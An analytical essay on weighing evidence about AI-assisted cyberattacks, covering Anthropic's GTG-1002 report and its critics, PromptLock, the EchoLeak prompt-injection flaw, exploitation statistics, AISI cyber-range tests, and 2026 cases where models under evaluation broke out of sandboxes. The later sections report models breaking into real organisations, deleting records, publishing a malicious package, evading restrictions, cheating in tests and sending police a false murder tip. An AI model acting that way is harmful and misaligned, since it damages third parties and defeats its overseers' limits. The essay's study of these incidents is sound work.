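The speed of the requests is weaker evidence of AI autonomy than Anthropic suggests. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which the company treats as proof of autonomy. No human types that fast, so a machine must have sent them, but ordinary scanning programs work at the same speed without making any decisions. Anthropic's announcement originally put the peak at thousands of requests *per second*, which the company corrected the next day.

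The 80 to 90% figure also includes work that was not useful, such as the hours and requests Claude spent pursuing an imaginary password. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the figure partly because people had to correct such errors. She told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that the campaign looked like a hybrid, with an AI coordinating the steps under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the story was plausible but probably overstated.

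Anthropic withheld the logs and its rule for counting steps. Independent analysts could settle how the work was divided between Claude and people by classifying each step in a random sample of the logs, using a rule they had published beforehand. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that Claude carried out most of the individual steps and that people did most of the planning.

### What was the uplift?

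Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a "preliminary estimate" that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. He did not explain how Anthropic had arrived at this figure. Anthropic may have calculated it from its estimate that the operator did between a tenth and a fifth of the work. If the operator did a tenth, the whole job would take ten such people, but if the operator did a fifth, it would take five.

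This arithmetic assumes that a team without Claude would do by hand everything that Claude did. Hackers have used programs to scan networks and test passwords for decades, so a team without Claude might need fewer people than this estimate. But if the group could not have found nine more skilled people, Claude's help was worth more to it than their salaries. CyberScoop reported that Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote after the announcement that nobody yet knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

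The results do not show how much AI helped the attackers either. If four of the 30 attempted intrusions succeeded, that would be an excellent result for a group that normally breaks into one in 30 targets, but a poor one for a group that normally breaks into half. Anthropic published no figures on what GTG-1002 had achieved without AI, and may not have any.

Graham told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques, so any uplift must have come from speed and scale. To measure it, investigators would have to compare the campaign with the group's earlier ones, for example by the number of organisations each operator attacked in a month. Researchers could also have similar teams attack the same test systems, some with AI and some without, although this would only show what uplift was possible.

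### The critics' case

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf ones that defenders can already detect. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without indicators, other organisations can't tell whether GTG-1002 attacked them too.

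A month before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity described a group that was probably using AI and was thought to be linked to China, and it published indicators of compromise. The Stack contrasted this with Anthropic's report, which named none of the hacking tools. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained in The Stack that almost nothing in Anthropic's report was verifiable.

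Some critics also saw a commercial or political motive. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity consultant, dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt, according to heise. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not neutral either, because Meta competed with Anthropic and released its own models openly. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had praised a Claude model for finding a complex vulnerability, but an outside researcher then pointed out that the model seemed to have made it up.

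In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that AI models would serve attackers far better than everyone else, and asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. He seems to confuse the share of the work Claude did, which Anthropic had estimated, with Claude's success rate. Anthropic never claimed that 90% of the work succeeded.

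The missing indicators are a serious fault, but they mostly affect the first two claims. With a list of server addresses, victims could identify themselves and other firms could check the attribution, but the list would barely help anyone judge whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work. The point about off-the-shelf tools concerns uplift and is only partly convincing, because an operator who can run ordinary tools against many organisations at once may gain a lot. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the worrying part was how far the AI had coordinated them.

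### The replies

Several details in the report reflect badly on Anthropic's product. Claude invented results, and attackers used it against government agencies for up to two weeks before the company noticed. A firm that only wanted to advertise could have left out the invented results, which make Claude look less reliable and the attack less autonomous. The story as a whole is less clearly against the company's interest, because some customers will take the spies' use of Claude as evidence that it is capable enough for their own work.

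Anthropic also has usage logs that nobody else can see, and a victim's records seldom show what part AI played in an attack. Outsiders would therefore have trouble confirming Anthropic's account of AI's role even if it were entirely accurate.

The company did share indicators privately. Klein said it had given them to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Graham testified that the partners included other leading AI companies. Some outsiders have therefore been able to look for the same attackers, which makes it even less likely that the company invented the whole incident. But readers don't know what the partners found, and private sharing doesn't help a hospital or ministry that never received the indicators.

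MITRE, an American nonprofit, added the campaign to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, in the version dated April 28, 2026 (*Updates*, 2026). The entry attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group and matches it to 26 techniques and sub-techniques, the kind of list that djnn had found missing from the original report. Defenders can now compare the campaign with others more easily.

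However, MITRE supports all 26 with the same source, Anthropic's full report. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* also lists a better-supported case, the attacks against Polish energy companies in December 2025, for which it cites Poland's national computer emergency team and two security firms. Those investigators disagreed about which Russian intelligence service was responsible. When several teams have examined the evidence, readers can at least see which parts of a story are in doubt.

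### How far a report from an interested party should move a reader

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25), to the claim that AI did most of the work in an attack. The company that makes the AI then publishes a dramatic report supporting the claim. The chance of such a report might be 80% if the claim is true and still 40% if it is false, because the company benefits from the story and can choose a flattering way to count. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises the odds to 0.5 and the probability to 33%.

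Next, a government committee repeats the company's account without checking it. It would have done so whether or not the account was accurate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should not change their estimate. Finally, independent analysts examine the logs and agree with the company. They would agree 60% of the time if the claim were true and 6% of the time if it were false.

| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
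|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| The company's report | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| A committee repeats it | 50% | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| Independent analysts agree | 60% | 6% | 10 | 83% |

Agreement from the independent analysts raises the reader's confidence much more, because they would rarely agree with a false claim. They have their own access to the evidence and gain nothing from a particular answer, so their agreement counts for more even if they are no cleverer or more honest than the company's staff.

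The numbers are invented, but the real case involved similar repetition. In its letter inviting Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) introduced its summary of the campaign with "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". MITRE's entry is also close to repetition, but its staff might have rejected an incoherent account, so the entry's likelihood ratio is perhaps slightly above 1.

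A single report can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Companies very rarely invent an entire campaign and report it to the authorities, so for the claim that an attack took place, the likelihood ratio of Anthropic's report might be 100. A reader who started at 20% would then end at 96%. The report is weaker evidence for its claim about AI's share of the work, because exaggerating that share is much easier and nobody outside the company could catch it. Admissions against the company's interest raise the ratio for this second claim somewhat, because a company determined to exaggerate would be less likely to include them.

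By the same reasoning, a lack of confirmation counts against a claim only if a true claim would be expected to get confirmed. If a report describes a large theft of personal data and no victim or regulator has mentioned it after a year, readers should be suspicious. The same silence should matter much less for a quiet case of espionage.

### The September 2026 report

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published another set of cases of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and propaganda. The company describes them as its most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common any kind of attack is. Anthropic's separate study of 832 banned accounts is better suited to that question.

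One case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its client organisations. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can give access to an account without its password, from over 40 corporate cloud systems. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

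The evidence is fuller than in 2025. For the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic listed internet addresses the attackers operated from, their Telegram groups and the places they sent stolen data. The company also marked some statements as the attackers' own, writing, for example, that the operators "claimed" they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

Anthropic did not name the software provider or its customers. "Nearly all of the work" is even vaguer than "80 to 90%", and Anthropic again did not explain how it counted the work. The company did define uplift this time, and proposed judging it by speed, scale and depth. For the theft from the 200 customers, it gave figures for speed and scale but no comparison with what the same criminals could do before. A script can copy thousands of tokens quickly once someone has written it, so the useful comparison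 would be how long a hacker without AI would have needed to understand the provider's systems and write that script.

News coverage nevertheless focused on uplift. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, based the claim of uplift on Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That judgement may well be right, since Anthropic's investigators can see how much their users understand. One attacker, apparently working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, mostly connected with European politics. But no one has published a count of how many lone hackers managed something similar before AI.

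There is also no outside confirmation of the theft from the 200 customers. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026), published in *Fortune*, retells the account in Anthropic's report without quoting a victim or an independent investigator. With 200 organisations affected, some public evidence seems likely to emerge eventually, unless they don't have to disclose the theft of that kind of data.

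Two other cases in the report have better support. Anthropic connected one group of hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and noted that Microsoft had described the same method of theft through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026. In a propaganda case in the Central African Republic, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner started Anthropic's inquiry, and independent reporting confirmed who was involved. This corroboration strengthens the claims about what happened and who did it, but the claims about how much of the work AI did still rest on Anthropic's logs.

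Anthropic also reported that it had found no hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. This claim favours the company, and its value depends on how much misuse the company would have noticed. In 2025 the operators of GTG-1002 worked for up to two weeks before Anthropic detected them.

### Questions to ask of any report

1. What did the original report claim, and did the headline add anything?
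2. Has a victim, regulator or court confirmed the harm?
3. Did the investigators publish indicators of compromise, or at least share them with someone who could object?
4. Who else would fit the evidence for the attribution?
5. Is AI's share a share of actions, time or decisions, and does it include the preparation?
6. What could the same attacker have done with ordinary tools?
7. What does the publisher gain from the story, and which details go against that interest?
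8. Do later sources have evidence of their own, or do they all cite the first one?

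## From a laboratory demonstration to an attack in use

Security researchers often demonstrate attacks that no criminal has tried. Such an attack becomes common only if four conditions hold. It must work on real targets with working defences, and attackers must be able to get the tools. It must also be cheaper or get better results than their current methods, because a gang that earns well from stolen passwords has little reason to change. Finally, defenders must fail to fix the weakness quickly.

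Some attack software that spread in Britain in autumn 2026 seems to have met all four. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned about AI-driven programs designed for authorised security tests. Attackers had combined them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, and organisations in several sectors reported incidents. The programs made attacks faster and cheaper, and exploited familiar weaknesses that the victims had not fixed. The NCSC saw no new abilities in them, so an attack evidently doesn't have to be technically novel to spread.

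### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called "the first AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them. It normally contains finished code, but PromptLock sent fixed written instructions to a freely available language model, which wrote the malicious scripts during the attack. According to ESET, the program could decide for itself whether to copy or encrypt files, and its scripts ran on Windows, Linux and macOS.

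NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies the program as a prototype by Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues. They built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack for someone who can't write code. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* traces the confusion to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files, where the researchers had uploaded their prototype and ESET found it. On September 3 ESET added a correction to its article, but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

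That is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but many readers will have understood it to mean a crime. A file on VirusTotal shows only that somebody wrote it, whereas an infected company or a ransom payment would have been evidence of an attack. ESET's press release called PromptLock a proof of concept in the text but not in the headline. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* nevertheless reported that ESET had claimed to find it "in the wild", which in security means in use against real victims. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) notes no actual harm but a credible potential for it, which makes PromptLock a hazard in the OECD's terms.

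Attackers could easily have obtained the tools, since the language model was free. It is much less clear whether PromptLock would have worked better than their existing methods. Ordinary ransomware already encrypts files reliably, so a language model would mainly help people who cannot program, or those who want code that differs from one victim to the next and is harder to recognise by its fingerprint. Defenders also had no single flaw to fix, because PromptLock is a way of building malicious programs that does not depend on a particular software vulnerability.

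NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts later found that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses language models. The prototype therefore anticipated a kind of malware that attackers came to use, though the university has an interest in that interpretation. The finding doesn't show that those attackers copied the prototype or that their programs worked better than ordinary malware.

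### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial AI assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use prompt injection to make Copilot send out private data. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

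Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

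That score measures how bad an attack could be and does not estimate how likely one is. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows the two separately in an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total, but entered "none" under exploitation. CISA made this assessment three days after publication, so it reflects what was known then.

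A Microsoft spokesman, quoted by Windows Central, said the company had dealt with the problem before it affected customers. Microsoft is well placed to know, because Copilot runs on its servers, but it also has an obvious interest in reporting that no customers were harmed. Outsiders can't search those servers, so the most they can say with confidence is that there are no known victims.

EchoLeak came closer to practical use than PromptLock. It worked on a real product whose default settings left most organisations exposed, and an attacker would have needed little more than carefully worded text. It did not meet the last condition, because Microsoft could fix the flaw for every customer at once. When customers run software themselves, each customer must install the fix, and many never do. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that 38% of exploitation attempts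 were aimed at vulnerabilities published more than ten years earlier.

The fix closed one vulnerability of a common type. Willison had already seen the same type in a dozen other products. He expects it wherever an AI system can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Investigators have since found prompt injection in use outside the laboratory.

Other companies may also respond less well than Microsoft did. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for researchers to report flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among those that took a position on prompt injection, 71% accepted reports of it. For jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules, 27% accepted reports.

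### How many published vulnerabilities attackers use

Most known flaws never lead to a known attack. The table gives four measures of how often attackers exploit published vulnerabilities. The first comes from Cyentia, a research firm that works on predicting exploitation, and the others come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks it.

| What the measure compares | Share |
|---|---|
| All published vulnerabilities, and those ever seen exploited | About 6% |
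| Vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026, and those first seen exploited in that period | 1.4% |
| 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI tools, and the 14 seen exploited | 1.3% |
| 126 published vulnerabilities from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and the one seen exploited | 0.8% |

The 6% is a running total over many years, while the other figures mostly concern recent flaws that attackers have had little time to use. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities with their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Some of these are older flaws, so the 1.4%, which is the ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities, will not equal the share of this year's vulnerabilities that attackers eventually use. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier.

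The share of vulnerabilities exploited soon after publication fell because more were published. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports a forecast of about 66,000 published vulnerabilities for the year and a count running 46% above the original forecast, partly because AI tools find so many. VulnCheck (2026) found that the number exploited within 31 days of publication had stayed at roughly 200.

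VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but only 126 had become published vulnerabilities. A low rate of exploitation among these vulnerabilities is good news, but it is partly what defenders would expect if the finders told the software's makers first.

All these shares are minimums, because an attack is counted only if investigators notice it and work out which flaw let the attacker in. Official lists, such as CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, have the same limit. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the date a flaw enters CISA's catalogue does not show when exploitation began. Changes in cataloguing also affect the totals. VulnCheck connects a jump in exploited vulnerabilities from 2024 with security firms starting to assign many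 more catalogue numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for a popular website program.

Even if investigators had noticed only one in four exploited vulnerabilities, the true share would be 24%, and most vulnerabilities would still be unused. But the comparison is rough for AI systems. Bieringer and colleagues argue that the standard catalogues suit AI flaws poorly, because one weakness can affect many different models and researchers often cannot share the details without revealing a company's model or data.

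The base rate is also only a starting point for judging a particular flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days, using information such as its age and whether anyone has published attack code for it. Cyentia found that about half of the vulnerabilities with a score of at least 10% were exploited, and that this group included 80% of all exploited vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't fully check the scores, because the organisation behind EPSS does not share its underlying data, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes. *FORGE* (2026) cites research finding that severe flaws often had low scores, or none, when they entered CISA's catalogue.

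Published attack code is becoming weaker evidence that an attack works. CIO Dive reports that the number of exploits VulnCheck tracked rose by 16.5% in 2025, largely because of AI-written proof-of-concept code, much of which did not work.

### What cyber capability tests measure

A proof of concept shows that one attack can work. Capability tests measure how much of an attack an AI model can carry out by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. According to its April 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

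AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the NCSC. The range follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168. Both successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

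With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, all the runs were on the same network, so they show that the models could reliably defeat Zero Energy but are much weaker evidence of what share of real companies the models could defeat.

The range had automatic defences but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access. It had no cloud systems or real users, and was smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. Because of a configuration error, the models started with more internal access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI considers that they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about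 breaking into one.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. Doing so was sensible for measuring ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader help with security work.

Other limits of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better instructions or more computing time might have improved the results. Evaluators also need to check how a model got its score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which all five models sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules.

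Tests on real systems fill part of the gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Irregular, a security company, asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, at least doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's score at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. AISI also had models search a staging copy of its research platform for misconfigurations, and they helped its staff find and fix several real faults. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) mentions that some models have even reached outside systems during tests, mostly by basic means.

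A price of $168 probably won't deter many attackers, but the test had no human team for comparison. Thesis9 criticises coverage that compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so that comparison doesn't measure uplift.

Lack of access to the tools is probably a temporary obstacle. In tests on The Last Ones, open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model may fail more often, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude, and so might accept a high failure rate.

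### The NCSC's statement of December 2026

The NCSC published Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's results appeared. Its conclusions are more cautious than its title. The agency warned readers not to take the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

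The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of two official security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, and it expected open models to reach comparable abilities during 2027. It advised organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

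These are expert judgements about what attackers could do, not a count of attacks. The agency didn't quantify the "proportion" of vulnerable networks or estimate how many attackers would try. Its statement is good evidence that the first of the four conditions, success against real targets, may already hold for badly defended companies.

### Poor evidence of present risk, or the only warning?

Sceptics have a strong case that demonstrations reveal little about present risk, since most have not been followed by known attacks. Attackers are known to have used only about one in seventeen published vulnerabilities, and they have not used those found with AI at a higher rate than the rest. PromptLock had no victims, and EchoLeak had no known victims. Software makers fixed record numbers of flaws in 2026, but by early November experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK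 faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

The best numbers supporting this case are old by the standards of AI, which weakens it. VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, and OpenAI released all three models in the Zero Energy test between July and November. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Later models exceeded that trend, so a low rate of attacks with last year's tools is limited evidence about the rate with this year's.

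Supporters of the opposite view argue that waiting for incident counts on rare and severe attacks means waiting until the damage has happened. Suppose an attack that would shut down a country's hospitals has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a new AI ability raises this to 10%. The chance of three years without such an attack would be 94% at the old rate and 73% at the new one. Three quiet years would be only 1.3 times as likely at the old rate, so they would barely help anyone tell whether the danger had grown. If the attack would cost $10 billion, the new ability would meanwhile add $800 million a year to the expected loss.

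This argument shows why counts fail for rare events, but a demonstration can't establish the 10% either. It can show that an attack has become possible, but somebody still has to judge how many people would want to carry it out and how often they would succeed. Failed attempts, small attacks by the same method and criminals' efforts to obtain the tools can also give early warning of a disaster, if someone detects and reports them.

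Each kind of evidence answers a different question:

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Can this attack work under the stated conditions? |
| Capability test | How much of an attack can this model carry out in this environment? |
| Authorised test on a live, defended network | Would the defenders notice and stop it? |
| Trial with and without AI | How much uplift could attackers get? |
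| Confirmed incident | Has anyone done it to a real victim? |
| Share of vulnerabilities exploited | How often do attackers take up known flaws? |
| Repeated counts with known exposure | How common are such attacks, and are they increasing? |

Policymakers often have to act with only the evidence in the first few rows. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dilemma is less severe for precautions that are useful anyway. The NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to patch the rest within hours. Both steps also protect against ordinary hackers, so a demonstration is enough to justify them. If restrictions on AI models are burdensome and also hinder defenders,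 policymakers need better evidence that attackers would use the demonstrated ability and that the restrictions would stop them.

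## Break-ins by AI models during their developers' own tests

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations during several tests of their hacking skills. The AI companies involved have logs of the runs in which nothing went wrong, but nobody has such logs for criminal attacks. These cases are therefore better than most for estimating how often harm occurs, though the estimate depends heavily on which runs are counted.

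### The disclosed cases

The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face were taking CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find new software vulnerabilities. They used such a vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own logs and found that Claude models had broken into three more organisations.

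Those models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the tests. The table lists these cases and two that Anthropic and AISI disclosed later.

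| Disclosed in 2026 | Model | What it reached | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Several OpenAI models | Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face, which published its account on July 16 |
| July 30 | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company's login details and a database of live data | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| July 30 | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious program, and a security company's database | Anthropic, on July 24 |
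| July 30 | An internal Anthropic research model | One company's web application | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| August 4 | Claude Mythos 5, tested by AISI | Real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs | AISI |
| September 9 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most harmful of its first three. The real company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September report adds that the model deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then a security company's scanner had run it, and the model used the company's login details to gain further access. The research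 model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so Anthropic took up to about three months to find them. It notified the organisations on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. If Anthropic had not searched its logs, the public would probably never have learned that an AI model was responsible.

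AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Martin reported that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. According to a September 21 headline in his outlet, The Record, Google said Gemini had breached three companies.

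### The October review and the false murder tip

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

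Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It described the real-world impact as "minimal". That is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. The report presents the cases as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such break-ins happen.

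The Philadelphia police did come forward about a false homicide tip sent by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

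The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, compared with three days for the July break-ins. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their own records showed that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

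No investigator wasted time on the tip, so the harm was small. The case also isn't clearly a security incident, because anyone may fill in a public form and the model gained no unauthorized access. But it shows how long a false statement to the police can go unnoticed when neither the sender's staff nor the recipient reads it.

After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes earlier changes. The company paused its cyber evaluations and some of its training, then resumed most of this work with software that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep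 the internet off by default, check that every exercise has a solution, and tell the model what it may attack.

### Calculating a rate per run

Criminals' failed attempts and abandoned plans mostly leave no public trace, so nobody knows how many attacks could have succeeded. In its own tests, a developer knows when each run started and which model was tested, and it can count the uneventful runs. It can also restart a run from the middle with one detail changed to see whether the model acts differently.

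Anthropic has published figures from which outsiders can calculate a rate. They give very different answers:

| Events counted | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs with a break-in (July search) | 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs with a break-in (September search) | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
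| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions (AISI's test) | 43 runs with the internet deliberately switched on | 1 in 5 |

The rate in AISI's test is nearly 5,000 times the rate from July. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since not every unsanctioned action is a break-in. Most of it probably comes from how often the models had a chance to break in. Claude *could* have obtained internet access in the 141,006 runs, but many of them may have offered no real way out. If only 2,000 had a live connection, the July rate would be 1 in 333. The 481 million transcripts include many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so the rate across them is nearly meaningless as a measure of how models behave when they can attack something.

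AISI's figure is the most useful for predicting what Mythos 5 would do in a similar test with an open connection, but it is imprecise and covers only one model. Nine cases in 43 independent runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36% for the true rate.

The rate also depends on what counts as an event. Four of the six runs in the July count attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are hardly independent. Counting the organisations attacked instead of the runs halves the rate to 1 in 47,000.

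Anthropic has also published rates per completion (a single response by a model). *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. Even rates this low can add up, because an agent may produce a thousand completions in one long task. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, nearly 10% of such tasks would include at least one case.

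### How missed cases change the rate

Even with complete logs, someone has to find the harmful runs in them. If a search finds six harmful runs and those are 60% of the total, the true number is ten. The search can also miss whole groups of runs, which makes the estimate of exposure wrong too.

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It included the fourth break-in, which happened in January.

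Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

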